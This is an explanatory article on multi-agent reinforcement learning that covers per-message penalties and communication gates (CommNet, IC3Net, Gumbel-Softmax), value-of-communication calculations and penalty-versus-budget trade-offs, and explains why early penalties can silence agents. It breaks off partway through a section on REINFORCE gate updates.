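# Learning when to communicate: message penalties in multi-agent reinforcement learning and why they can silence agents

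## How agents learn to send messages, and why messages are charged for

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. In the cooperative version, they all share one reward. Each agent usually sees only part of the environment, so what one knows could help the others. Since 2016, researchers have trained neural-network agents to share what they know in a code that the agents develop during training. Sending messages uses resources in any real system, and a common way to teach agents to send fewer is to subtract a small penalty from their reward for each one. This sometimes makes the agents stop sending altogether, even when a message would have raised their reward by more than the penalty.

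### A team with partial views

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it with a set of agents, a set of environment states, and a set of actions for each agent. One function gives the probability of the next state once all the agents have acted, and another gives the probability of what each agent then observes. The whole team shares one reward function. The episode has either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. The agents can't see the state, and each chooses its actions based on its own history of actions and observations. The goal is to find the set of individual policies with the highest expected total reward.

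In a Dec-POMDP, a message is an action that one agent takes and the others observe, and any penalty for sending it is included in the reward. Amato mentions a variant, the Dec-POMDP-Com, that lists messages and their penalties separately, but an ordinary Dec-POMDP can express the same problems. The learning algorithm therefore can't distinguish a message penalty from a drop in reward caused by doing badly at the task.

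In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) used a small game to show how messages help agents coordinate. Each round, the game draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each agent pulls one of five levers at the same time. The reward grows with the number of different levers pulled. Each agent sees only its own number in the pool, so without messages it doesn't know who the other four are. With messages, the five can compare numbers and, for instance, pick levers in the order of those numbers. The team trained by reinforcement learning covered 94% of the levers with a communication channel and 59% without one.

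Five agents who pull levers at random cover 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the levers on average, and no silent strategy can do noticeably better. The silent team had therefore learned to play worse than chance, and communication added about 27 points rather than the 35 that separate the two teams' scores. Any estimate of how much messages help depends on how well the team without them was trained.

### From a shared code to a gate

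Agents start training without a protocol, which is a shared code that lets a message change the receiver's behavior in a useful way. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why trial and error is slow to find one. A sender gains from a useful message only if the receiver already interprets it correctly and acts on it. If the receiver doesn't, training pushes the sender away from that message. The receiver gains nothing by attending to a channel that carries only noise, so useful messages and correct interpretation have to appear together, more or less by luck.

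One way to train the sender is to pass gradients through the communication channel. During training, the message is a vector of real numbers that goes directly from the sender's network into the receiver's. Backpropagation can then calculate how a small change in the message would have changed the receiver's error. The sender's network is updated using this result, so it doesn't have to find the right message by trial and error.

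CommNet, the system that Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced alongside the lever game, relies on the same idea with a very plain message. Each agent sends its hidden state, the vector in which its network summarises what it has taken in so far, and each agent receives the average of the others' hidden states:

$$h_j^{i+1} = f(h_j^i, c_j^i), \qquad c_j^{i+1} = \frac{\sum_{k \neq j} h_k^{i+1}}{J-1}$$

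Here $h_j$ is the hidden state of agent $j$, $c_j$ is what it receives, $k$ runs over the other agents, $J$ is the number of agents, and $i$ counts rounds of communication (or time steps, in the recurrent version). All agents share the same weights, so one network learns both to send and to receive. Agents can join or leave during an episode because an average can be taken over any number of terms in any order.

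CommNet agents send a message every round, even when they have nothing to report. Sukhbaatar and colleagues inspected the messages in a traffic task and found that most of the vectors were close to zero. They suggest this may be because the agents share a channel, and nobody could understand the messages if everyone talked at once. But a near-zero vector takes up as much of the channel as any other, so reducing channel use requires agents that can choose not to send a message.

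IC3Net gave agents that option. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added a gate, the part of an agent that decides at each step whether its message goes out (1) or not (0):

$$g_j^{t+1} = f^g(h_j^t), \qquad g_j^{t+1} \in \{0,1\}$$

$$h_j^{t+1}, s_j^{t+1} = \mathrm{LSTM}\big(e(o_j^t) + c_j^t,\; h_j^t,\; s_j^t\big)$$

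$$c_j^{t+1} = C\,\frac{\sum_{k \neq j} g_k^{t+1}\, h_k^{t+1}}{J-1}$$

The LSTM is a recurrent network whose memory consists of $h$ and $s$. Its input is the agent's encoded observation $e(o)$ together with the incoming message $c$. $C$ is a learned matrix. The gate network $f^g$ is a single layer that outputs probabilities for "send" and "don't send", and it sets the gate for the next time step. The divisor stays at $J-1$ however many gates are shut, so when only one agent in a team of ten sends a message, the others receive it at one ninth of its strength. IC3Net also gives each agent its own reward instead of a team average, so the same design can be used in tasks where agents compete.

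### Training a switch

A gate that outputs 0 or 1 blocks backpropagation. Nudge the weights a little and the output either stays put or jumps, so there is no slope to follow. IC3Net gets round this with REINFORCE, which treats the setting of the gate as one more action. After each episode it updates the gate's weights ψ by

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\gamma^t\,(G_t - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(g_t \mid h_t)$$

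where α is the step size, $G_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards and $b$ is a baseline, typically an estimate of the reward to be expected. If things went better than expected, whatever the gate did at step $t$ becomes more likely, and if they went worse it becomes less likely. Over many episodes this points in the right direction. In any single episode, though, $G_t$ also reflects the other agents' moves, the other gates and plain luck. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, describe the estimator accordingly as unbiased, with high variance and slow convergence.

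Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, says this variance makes IC3Net's communication rate, the share of possible messages actually sent, fluctuate during training. On a search task with ten agents, the rate's standard deviation over 1,000 epochs was 0.15. But this can't fully explain the fluctuation, because Kaman's replacement gate follows a fixed rule and isn't trained, and its rate varied more in the same comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

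Gumbel-Softmax, the method that Jang and colleagues proposed, offers a different way through the switch. Let $x$ hold the gate's two scores, one for open and one for shut. Add to each score a random number $n = -\log(-\log u)$, with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the larger sum. This draws open or shut with exactly the probabilities that the scores imply. Now swap the hard pick for a soft one:

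$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\big((x + n)/\tau\big)$$

The result is differentiable everywhere, but it is a blend of open and shut, and a message can't be 30% sent. The straight-through step fixes this by computing $\mathrm{stopgrad}(\mathrm{onehot}(\arg\max y) - y) + y$, where stopgrad tells backpropagation to treat the bracket as a constant. The two copies of $y$ cancel in the forward pass, so the gate is exactly 0 or 1, while the backward pass uses only the gradient of the smooth $y$. This mismatch biases the gradient. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that a smaller temperature τ gives low bias but high variance. The straight-through step is useful for a gate because the gradient passes through the receivers' networks and so reflects the effect of this particular message, whereas REINFORCE uses only the total reward that followed.

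### Three tasks for testing gates

Much of the evidence on message penalties comes from three small simulated tasks.

Secret is the simplest task. In *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021), five agents act for 20 steps, each choosing from 20 actions at every step. One action gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. The rewarded action stays the same for the whole episode, and only one agent knows which it is. An uninformed agent that guesses at random scores 1 point per episode on average. A message takes one step to arrive, so even an agent that uses it perfectly can expect only slightly more than 19 points. The informed agent needs to broadcast only once, at the first step, provided that the receivers remember the message.

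In Predator-Prey, several predators with a short field of view search a square grid for a prey that doesn't move. At each step a predator moves one cell or stays put, and once it reaches the prey it remains there. In Singh and colleagues' version, a predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey. After that it gains 0.05 per step in the "mixed" setting, 0.05 times the number of predators on the prey in the cooperative setting, and 0.05 divided by that number in the competitive one. Episodes last at most 20, 40 and 80 steps on 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 grids, respectively. The results tables list 3, 5 and 10 predators for these grids, but the appendix lists 5, 10 and 20. Vijay and colleagues use ten predators on the largest grid, give each a reward of 1 per step on the prey, and count an episode as a success only if all ten are on the prey at once.

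Predator-Prey scores for the same method can differ by a factor of two between papers. On the 10×10 mixed task, Singh and colleagues report that IC3Net needed 13.0 steps on average, while Kaman, whose training settings follow theirs, got 27.2. A new method therefore needs to be compared with baselines run from the same code.

Traffic Junction comes from Sukhbaatar and colleagues. Cars enter a grid at random and follow fixed routes through a crossing, either advancing one cell or braking at each step. A collision carries a 10-point penalty. To discourage cars from never moving, each car also loses 0.01 times the number of steps since it arrived, at every step. An episode with any collision counts as a failure. In the original, cars could see the cells next to them. Singh and colleagues removed this view, so a car knows its own position and route but learns about other cars only from messages.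 Their easy version has up to 5 cars on a 7×7 grid for 20 steps, the medium one 10 cars on 14×14 for 40 steps, and the hard one 20 cars at four connected junctions on 18×18 for 60 steps. Their text describes the medium version with 20 cars and two junctions, but their table lists 10 cars and one junction, which matches the original game. Training starts with light traffic and adds cars gradually.

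The table below compares teams that always send messages against the silent baseline, which is the same kind of team trained with no channel. For Traffic Junction, the baseline is the better of the two silent teams that Singh and colleagues trained, and for Secret, it is the reward a team would get by guessing.

| Task | Measure | No channel | Always sending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Reward of an uninformed agent, out of 20 | about 1 | 19.0 | Vijay and colleagues |
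| Predator-Prey, 20×20 | Episodes with all ten on the prey | 14% | 79% | Vijay and colleagues |
| Traffic Junction, easy | Episodes without a collision | 30% | 93% | Singh and colleagues |
| Traffic Junction, medium | Episodes without a collision | 3% | 89% | Singh and colleagues |
| Traffic Junction, hard | Episodes without a collision | 47% | 72% | Singh and colleagues |

Drivers that send no messages do better at the hard junction than at the medium one, because cars arrive less often at the hard one. The medium junction is a much better test of whether agents still use their channel.

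### Free messages leave the gate open

How often IC3Net's agents learned to open their communication gates depended on which other agents shared the channel. Singh and colleagues ran Predator-Prey on the 5×5 grid with the prey as an extra agent. The prey couldn't move, but it could send messages, and it earned a reward of 0.05 for every step before a predator caught it. In all three reward settings, it learned to keep its gate shut, since any message risked giving away its position. The predators' gates were rarely open in the competitive setting, and then mostly before the sender had reached the prey. They were open some of the time in the mixed setting and almost always open in the cooperative setting.

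The authors concluded that in cooperative tasks it is simpler to fix the gate open, at 1.0, than to train it, and they did so for Traffic Junction. The learned gate did not make teams faster in the mixed setting either. On the 20×20 grid, a team with individual rewards and permanently open gates needed 50.2 steps on average, against 52.4 with learned gates, a difference well within the spread between runs.

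So IC3Net's gate is good at keeping information from rivals, which is a different task from saving bandwidth. Amato cites an older theoretical result that if messages are free, instant and noiseless, agents do best by sharing all their observations at every step. Cooperative agents that always leave the gate open when messages are free have therefore learned the right behavior for the problem as posed.

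In Secret, an agent that sends to its four teammates on each of the 19 steps when a message can still arrive in time sends 76 messages, though four would be enough. When Vijay and colleagues trained an IC3Net gate there with no message penalty, the agent who knew the secret sent 64 of its 76 possible messages on average. The other agents had nothing to tell anyone, but each still sent about 46, a rate of 61%. That is not far from 50%, which is roughly what one would expect when opening the gate doesn't affect the reward.

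### What the charge stands for

Outside a simulator, messages use up limited resources. *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on bandwidth. Vijay and colleagues add power and network capacity, and hope that communication that uses less of these resources would let teams of agents work in regions with poor networks. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) finds only a few methods that deal with limited bandwidth. Research on teams of language-model agents neglects such limits even more. According to *Communication to Completion* (2025), the mainstream frameworks rarely represent burdens such as delay or the effort of switching context.

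When one of the teammates is a person, extra messages do harm even if they put no burden on the network, because the person's attention is limited. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people miss the message that matters more often when there are more irrelevant ones, and that a heavy flow of messages makes earlier ones harder to remember. In the paper's experiments, where a human joined a team of agents in Traffic Junction, a suitable message frequency gave both the lowest mental load and the best team performance.

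The usual way to put such costs into training is a communication penalty λ, an amount that the designer subtracts for each message sent. The agents then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(r^t - \lambda \sum_j g_j^t\Big)\Big]$$

that is, task reward minus λ times the number of messages. The formula is simple, but the λ in one paper may not mean what it means in another. A broadcast to four teammates can count as one message or as four, which changes the price fourfold. The type of gate matters as well. With REINFORCE the penalty comes off the reward, so λ is in the same units as the points that agents earn. With Gumbel-Softmax it goes into the loss, next to the policy-gradient term, and the same number there can amount to a very different price. Vijay and colleagues, whose system ECNet trains on this objective, used λ = 0.1 for the first kind of gate in Secret and 0.01 for the second.

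The penalty also takes effect before the agents have a protocol. Zuo and colleagues object to the whole approach because it makes agents learn how to cooperate and when to be silent at the same time, and the agents may avoid the penalty by giving up coordination they need.

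## Working out what a message is worth before setting its price

A team that stops sending messages has made a mistake only if the messages would have brought in more reward than they cost. Judging this takes an estimate of what a message is worth. Let $R$ be the task reward, before any penalty, that the team collects from now until the end of the episode. The value of a message $m$ is the difference it makes to the expected reward:

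$$\mathrm{value}(m) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid m \text{ sent}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid m \text{ withheld}]$$

An agent should send a message if its value exceeds the penalty $C$ for sending it, and otherwise stay silent. In *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009) trace the idea to Howard, who in 1966 measured the value of information by how much it improves the best available plan.

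A message's value depends on the receiver as much as on the message. A message is worth nothing to an agent that already knows its content, can't act on it or doesn't understand it. Planning researchers studied this problem long before anyone trained neural networks to communicate. They assumed that agents understand each other from the start, and they gave the planner a full model of the task. Their results show what messages are worth to a team that already has a protocol, which is the right standard for judging whether a silent team loses anything by not communicating.

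### Putting messages into the decision problem

Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein (2000), in *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, split each time step into two parts. Each agent first decides whether to communicate, then chooses an action using whatever it has learned. An agent can communicate in three ways. It can tell another agent its own state, query the other's state, or "sync", after which both agents know both states.

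In their example, two robots start in opposite corners of a 4×4 grid. They want to meet as early as possible before a deadline, but a move sometimes lands a robot in the wrong cell or leaves it where it was. Each communication carries a fixed penalty, and moves carry none. Even in this small example, the best policy is infeasible to compute, because it can depend on everything a robot has done, seen and heard. A robot has five possible actions, each with up to five outcomes, and a message from the other robot can report any of 16 positions, so the number of possible histories can grow by a factor of hundreds at every step.

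Xuan and colleagues therefore used two rules of thumb. Under "no news is good news", the robots agree on a meeting point and sync only when a slip has ruined the plan. Under "silent commitment", they agree on a place and a deadline at the start and never communicate again. Silent commitment works far better than wandering at random, so it is the fairer baseline for measuring what messages add.

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, built a more general model, the COM-MTDP. It adds a set of messages to a Dec-POMDP and splits the reward in two:

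$$R(s, a, \sigma) = R_A(s, a) + R_\Sigma(s, \sigma), \qquad R_\Sigma(s, \sigma) \le 0$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the agents' joint action and $\sigma$ their joint message. The message term is never positive, so communicating brings agents no direct reward. Any benefit comes later, when a receiver with better information chooses a better action. Goldman and Zilberstein's Dec-POMDP-Com (2003) also has an alphabet of messages, a penalty for sending each one, and no penalty for silence. Becker and colleagues note that the two models are equivalent if agents remember everything they have seen and heard.

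Pynadath and Tambe used these models to determine how hard it is to decide whether a team can reach a given expected reward over a fixed number of steps. Each entry in the table is the complexity class for which the problem is complete, meaning the problem is among the hardest in that class.

| | Each agent sees the whole state | The agents' observations together reveal the state | Even together, they leave it uncertain |
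|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Messages at a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE |

Problems in P can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with their size. PSPACE problems need a polynomial amount of memory, but probably much more time. Theorists have proved that NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. When messages are free, a team that shares every observation can plan as if it were a single agent. When messages have a cost, this shortcut no longer works in general, and planning becomes as hard as it is without messages. Marcotte, Wang and colleagues observe that most methods that directly predict a message's effect on team reward can therefore handle only a few agents, states and actions.

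### Valuing a single message

A single message at a single moment is much easier to value. Pynadath and Tambe did this for two simulated helicopters, an escort and a transport, crossing enemy territory. The escort destroys a radar unit somewhere along the route. Until the transport learns that the radar is gone, it has to fly low, at half its normal speed. The team earns reward for each step that a helicopter spends at the destination, so the escort's message is worth the time it saves the transport. The message is worth less if the transport is likely to see the destruction for itself.

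A rule from an earlier system, STEAM, captures this with three numbers. The agent sends a message if

$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that teammates miss the event, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of the resulting lack of coordination, and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. Pynadath and Tambe varied both the cost of the message and the transport's chance of seeing the event from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They compared each rule with a policy that calculates, at the moment the radar is destroyed, whether sending now is better than never sending. Always sending lost 0.161 points on average relative to this policy, and never sending lost 0.160. STEAM lost 0.063 or 0.083, depending on the setting of $C_{mt}$. So even a crude estimate of a message's value can avoid about half or more of the loss from a fixed habit.

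They also searched all possible policies for the best one, which took more than 150 minutes, compared with less than five seconds for the calculation at a single moment. The search improved the result by only 0.011 points on average and 0.120 at most. The gain came from having the escort wait one step when the transport is likely to see the event, check whether the transport has sped up, and send the message only if it hasn't. The calculation at a single moment leaves out this option because it compares only sending now with never sending.

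### The myopic assumption

Comparing "now" with "never" is an example of the myopic assumption, that the current step is the only chance to communicate. Becker and colleagues studied it in teams where each agent knows its own state, and where any communication syncs the whole team at cost $C$. For agent $i$ with one teammate $j$, the net value of communicating is

$$\mathrm{VoC}(s_i) = \sum_{s_j} P(s_j)\,\big[V^*(s_i, s_j) - C - V(s_i, s_j)\big]$$

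where $P(s_j)$ is the probability, given their last sync and the time since, that the teammate is in state $s_j$. $V$ is the expected reward if both continue with their current plan, and $V^*$ is the expected reward if they sync and switch to the best new one. The agent communicates whenever the result is positive. The calculation takes time polynomial in the number of states per agent, though still exponential in the number of agents.

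Becker and colleagues identify two errors in this approach. One is that each agent assumes its teammates will never start a conversation. They give the example of Alice, who goes shopping for ingredients while Bob starts cooking. By the myopic calculation, Bob should keep calling to check whether anything has gone wrong. But he knows that Alice would call if something had, so her silence is evidence that the shopping is going well.

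A second example, with two rovers collecting rock samples, shows how wasteful this error can be. The first rover is equally likely to find a sample of type A or type B, and the second plans to collect an A. The team scores 12 if the samples match and 2 if they don't. When the first rover finds a B, a message is worth 10, because the second can then change its plan. The second rover doesn't know what the first has found, so it values a sync at 5, half of 10. It therefore initiates a sync every time the penalty is below 5, although half of these syncs are unnecessary.

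With a message penalty of 4.9, the rovers score 12 − 4.9 = 7.1 points, barely more than the 7 they would expect if they never communicated. With a penalty of 5, the second rover stops asking but the first still reports every B, so the team's expected score rises to 12 − 2.5 = 9.5. The higher penalty improved the result, which is a sign that the agents were valuing messages badly.

The remedy is to choose both agents' communication rules together. Becker and colleagues put the first agent's possible states in the rows of a table and the second agent's in the columns. Each cell holds the net gain from communicating in that pair of states, multiplied by the probability of the pair. An agent knows only its own row or column, and under the myopic rule it communicates if that row or column has a positive sum. In their example, one row adds up to 2 and one column to 1, so both agents communicate.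 But both sums include the same cell, worth 4, which should be counted only once. The cells in which communication happens therefore add up to −1, which is worse than staying silent. If only the first agent communicates, the total is 2. Finding the best combination of rules can take exponential time, but a simple search quickly finds one that neither agent can improve by changing its own rule alone.

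The other error is to ignore the future, which may lead an agent to communicate now when it would do better to wait until it knows more. Becker and colleagues correct this by comparing the value of communicating now with the expected value of communicating one step later. In a small example where both rovers might have news, waiting cut the expected number of syncs from 1 to 0.5 without reducing the task reward. Their Model-Lookahead method combines the two corrections and extends them several steps ahead.

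Model-Lookahead still isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, even if it looks ahead to the end of the task. The agents choose their ordinary actions as if nobody will communicate again, so they may avoid situations that are worthwhile only with close coordination. This can make a channel look less useful than it is.

In most cases, though, the myopic assumption makes agents communicate too much. Carlin concludes in *Decision-Theoretic Meta-reasoning in Partially Observable and Decentralized Settings* (2012) that both errors can have this effect. He and Zilberstein had already warned of overcommunication in *Myopic and Non-myopic Communication under Partial Observability* (2009), which extends the calculation to agents that can't fully observe even their own surroundings.

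Carlin tested the extended method on a standard problem in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before deciding which to open. The table gives the average score over ten steps, minus message penalties. "Periodic" means communicating at the best fixed interval, or not at all if that is better.

| Cost per communication | Never | Periodic | By estimated value | Communications per run, by estimated value |
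|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 12.9 | 22.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 0.72 |

A myopic version of the same method scored about 10% lower at message penalties of 5 and 10. Because this loss is modest, a designer who is only checking whether a penalty is reasonable can usually start with a myopic estimate.

The myopic assumption can't explain why trained agents fall silent, since it tends to make planners communicate too much. A more likely explanation is that $V^*$ assumes the whole team switches to the best new plan as soon as it syncs, which agents that are still learning don't do. Early in training, a message that could be worth 10 points to a competent receiver may be worth nothing to the actual receiver.

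### When a message already has a cost

All these calculations take the cost $C$ as given. Williamson, Gerding and Jennings (2009), in *Reward Shaping for Valuing Communications During Multi-Agent Coordination*, object that this cost is often arbitrary. If sending a message uses time, power or bandwidth that the agent needs for something else, the real cost is whatever the agent has to give up. They therefore make communication one of the agent's ordinary actions, so the agent has to choose between sending a message and doing something else.

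They also estimate the benefit without modelling every teammate's history. Each agent measures how far its beliefs have moved since the team last synced. If its beliefs haven't moved, it assumes its teammates will choose actions that fit with its own. If they have moved as far as possible, it assumes its teammates will act at random, which lowers the expected reward of any action that depends on them. On the tiger problem, the method used up to 30% fewer messages than the best earlier method and performed 30% better.

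Their objection affects the choice of λ. A robot that has to stop moving to transmit already loses reward through the delay. A penalty for the same delay would count it twice, and the break-even λ would be lower than one calculated as if transmitting didn't itself reduce reward.

### The break-even penalty in Secret

Secret, the task in which only one of five agents knows which of 20 actions is rewarded, is simple enough to work out by hand. The informed agent scores 20 whether or not it shares the secret. If it broadcasts at the first step, it sends four messages, one to each teammate. Each receiver's expected score then rises from about 1, the result of blind guessing, to about 19. The mean reward of the five agents rises by

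$$\frac{4 \times (19 - 1)}{5} = 14.4$$

and the break-even penalty, at which four messages cost exactly as much as they bring in, is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{14.4}{4} = 3.6$$

Blind guessing may be too weak a baseline. If agents can see their own rewards during the episode, an uninformed agent can try the actions one by one and stick with the one that works. It is equally likely to find that action on any try from the first to the twentieth, and it scores $21 - k$ points if it does so on try $k$, so it averages 10.5 points. Against this baseline, a broadcast raises the mean reward by only 4 × 8.5 / 5 = 6.8 points, and the break-even penalty falls to 1.7.

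The penalty that Vijay and colleagues used with a REINFORCE gate, λ = 0.1, is far below both figures. With that penalty, a team that sends four messages loses 0.4 points and gains at least 6.8. A team that goes silent under this penalty has therefore failed to learn something useful, since it would score higher by communicating.

Timing doesn't change this conclusion for agents that guess blindly. A receiver that learns the secret gains 0.95 points per remaining step, so an early broadcast is worth the most. But even at step 19, the last step at which a message can help, a first broadcast raises the mean reward by 0.76 points, or 0.19 per message, which is still more than the penalty of 0.1. A second broadcast is worth nothing to receivers that remember the first. The best policy for any penalty λ between 0 and 3.6 is therefore to broadcast once, immediately, so raising λ from 0.1 to 3 wouldn't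 make an ideal team send fewer messages.

These figures assume that the trainer subtracts the penalty for every message from the team's mean reward. If it uses the sum of the agents' rewards instead, the gain is 72 points and the break-even penalty is 18. If each agent learns only from its own reward, the informed agent gains nothing by sharing the secret, so any penalty gives it an incentive to stay silent. When a team goes silent, a designer should check whose reward each agent was maximising before blaming the learning algorithm.

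It is also a mistake to divide the benefit by all the messages sent by a team that broadcasts constantly. If five agents broadcast at each of the 19 useful steps, they send 380 messages, with an average value of 14.4 / 380, or about 0.04 each. Judged by this average, a penalty of 0.1 would seem too high, although the four messages that matter are worth 3.6 each.

By the same arithmetic, a team can do better by staying silent than by sending many messages, even when the penalty is low. With free messages, Vijay and colleagues' team sent roughly 248 per episode. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for these would be 24.8 points, more than the 14.4 points they could add. The team would score higher by sending none, and higher still by sending four well-chosen messages.

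In tasks too complex for such a calculation, a designer can compare a team that always communicates with a well-trained silent baseline, then estimate how many of the messages are needed. A poor baseline will inflate the estimated value of the messages, as it did in the lever game.

### A penalty or a budget

A designer who can't put a price on messages can set a budget instead. A budget $b$ is the largest share of possible messages that the agents may send. If $F(\pi)$ is the communication rate under policy $\pi$, the task is to maximise expected reward while keeping $F(\pi) \le b$. The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price:

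$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^\pi[R] - \lambda\,\big(F(\pi) - b\big)$$

The multiplier λ works like a communication penalty, except that the algorithm sets it. It applies to the communication rate, so its units differ from those of a penalty per message. If the agents exceed the budget, the algorithm raises λ. If the best policy stays below the budget, λ is zero and messages carry no penalty.

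Luo, Li and Pappas (2025, revised 2026), in *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications*, worked out exactly how prices and budgets correspond in a simpler setting. A sensor observes a system that moves randomly between states, and decides at each step whether to transmit the current state over an unreliable channel. A receiver estimates the state from what arrives. Errors count more the longer they last, and missed alarms count more than false ones. Luo and colleagues plotted the lowest achievable weighted error against the share of steps on which the sensor transmits.

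They proved that this curve falls in a series of straight segments, each flatter than the one before. Its steepness at any point is the value of communication there, meaning how much a little more communication would reduce the error cost. It is also the price at which the sensor is indifferent between transmitting slightly more and slightly less. The corners of the curve correspond to policies without randomness, and each corner is the best choice for a range of prices.

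A budget that falls on a corner therefore has matching prices, but no price is enough by itself to meet a budget between two corners. The only candidate is the slope of the segment between them, and at that price both corner policies and every mixture of them are equally good. At a slightly different price, the sensor chooses one corner policy or the other. To meet the budget exactly, it has to mix the two. In Luo and colleagues' method, the sensor makes a weighted random choice between them each time the system returns to a particular state, and follows the chosen policy until the next return.

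Secret is an extreme case. The team's mean reward is 4.8 when it guesses blindly with no messages and 19.2 with four messages, and further messages add nothing. An ideal team sends four messages if the penalty per message is below 3.6 and none if it is above, so no penalty will make it average two. A budget that averages two messages per episode can do this if the agent broadcasts in half of the episodes, which gives a mean reward of 12.

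Mixing policies is harder for a team than for one sensor. Luo and colleagues' receiver always follows the same estimation rule, so only the sensor needs to choose at random. If the receivers' actions also differ between the two policies, all the agents have to switch together, for instance by sharing a random number at the start of each episode. If they can't, the best policy for some budgets may be one that no penalty would produce. The proof also assumes that a planner finds the best policy for every penalty, but a learning algorithm may settle on a much worse one.

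A communication budget doesn't show how much communication is necessary. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the designer wants an error cost of at most 10 and allows the sensor to transmit on 20% of steps. A method that minimises errors within this budget uses all of it, although 2% would meet the target. Above about 15%, further transmissions make little difference.

The useful figure for a trained team is the lossless budget $b^*$, the lowest communication rate at which the team performs as well as with unlimited messages. In Secret, an ideal team needs four of 380 possible messages, so $b^*$ is about 1%. A budget of 10% would permit 38 messages, and the objective would not discourage the 34 that the team doesn't need.

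The two approaches also fail differently. If a designer sets λ = 4 in Secret, silence becomes the best policy and the team loses 14.4 points. If the designer sets the budget at half of what the team needs, an ideal team still sends half of its useful messages and keeps half of the benefit. A penalty makes more sense when each message uses up a known amount of whatever the reward measures, such as energy, because agents can then drop messages that use more than they gain the team. A budget suits a channel with a fixed capacity, where sending fewer messages than it can carry has no benefit.

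## Why a penalty from the first episode silences agents who would gain by talking

In Secret, the first broadcast is worth 3.6 points per message to a team that understands it and nothing to a team that has no protocol yet, but the penalty is the same for both. If the penalty applies from the first episode, sending messages lowers the agents' reward long before it can raise it, so training pushes them towards silence. Once they stop sending, they no longer get the practice they need to develop a protocol.

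### How the channel closes

When the sender and receiver are untrained, opening the gate barely changes the expected task reward but incurs the penalty λ. Training therefore makes the gate less likely to open, which is the right response while messages are of almost no use.

Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, worked this out for a very small case. A speaker is in one of two equally likely states and can say X, say Y or stay silent. A listener guesses the state. Both gain a point if the guess is right and lose one if it is wrong. The speaker's expected reward is

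$$-\alpha c + \alpha\beta\,(x_1 - x_2)(y_X - y_Y)$$

Here α is the probability that the speaker says something, $c$ is the price of doing so, and β is the probability that the listener pays attention. $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the probabilities of saying X in each state, and $y_X$ and $y_Y$ are the probabilities that the listener guesses state 1 after hearing X or Y. (The paper prints the second term with an extra factor of 2, which would give perfect communicators 2 points per round instead of 1.)

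With a perfect code, both brackets equal 1. In the experiments, all four probabilities started between 0.4 and 0.6, so neither bracket could exceed 0.2. With β starting at 0.75, a message was worth at most 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03 points, compared with 1 point for a pair that shares a code and always listens. Any penalty above 0.03 therefore made silence the better choice for the speaker at the start. Listening also carried a penalty, so the listener had the same reason to stop.

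Pairs of agents that learned by policy gradients, without modelling each other, succeeded less often as the message penalty rose. Lőrincz and colleagues argue that, at first, such a pair can find a code only by random drift, and that the time this takes grows exponentially with the penalty. Meanwhile, the probabilities of speaking and listening keep falling. The problem mostly went away when the agents could observe each other's rewards and work out each other's best response. It also goes away if one agent's behavior is fixed, because the other can then learn from it.

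In a neural network, a closed gate also cuts off the training that could make messages useful. The receiver's input is the gate's output $g$ multiplied by the message $m$, so the gradient that reaches the message encoder is also multiplied by $g$ and is zero when $g = 0$. The receiver then gets a vector of zeros, so it can't learn to interpret different messages. The sender's hidden state may still improve, because the sender uses it to choose its own actions, but nothing trains the rest of the path to the receiver.

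Vijay and colleagues saw agents stop communicating before they had learned to form meaningful messages. Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022), in *Over-communicate no more*, likewise found that speakers in a maze task sent few messages early in training when each message incurred a penalty.

Messages can stay useless for a long time. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained pairs of simulated robots for 15 million steps with a channel that had no message penalty and usually offered four symbols. For roughly the first 2 million steps, the senders in effect used only one symbol, so their messages carried no information. One channel that looked like a failure when it scored 0.38 reached 0.98 by 13 million steps. A penalty during the first 2 million steps would have punished the agents for sending empty messages on a channel that later worked almost perfectly.

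### A certain cost and an uncertain benefit

With a REINFORCE gate, the average update towards opening the gate is proportional to the difference between the expected reward with the gate open and with it shut. The penalty contributes exactly −λ to this difference. It applies at the step when the agent sends the message and doesn't depend on what other agents do. Over many episodes, the noise in single updates averages out, while the −λ remains.

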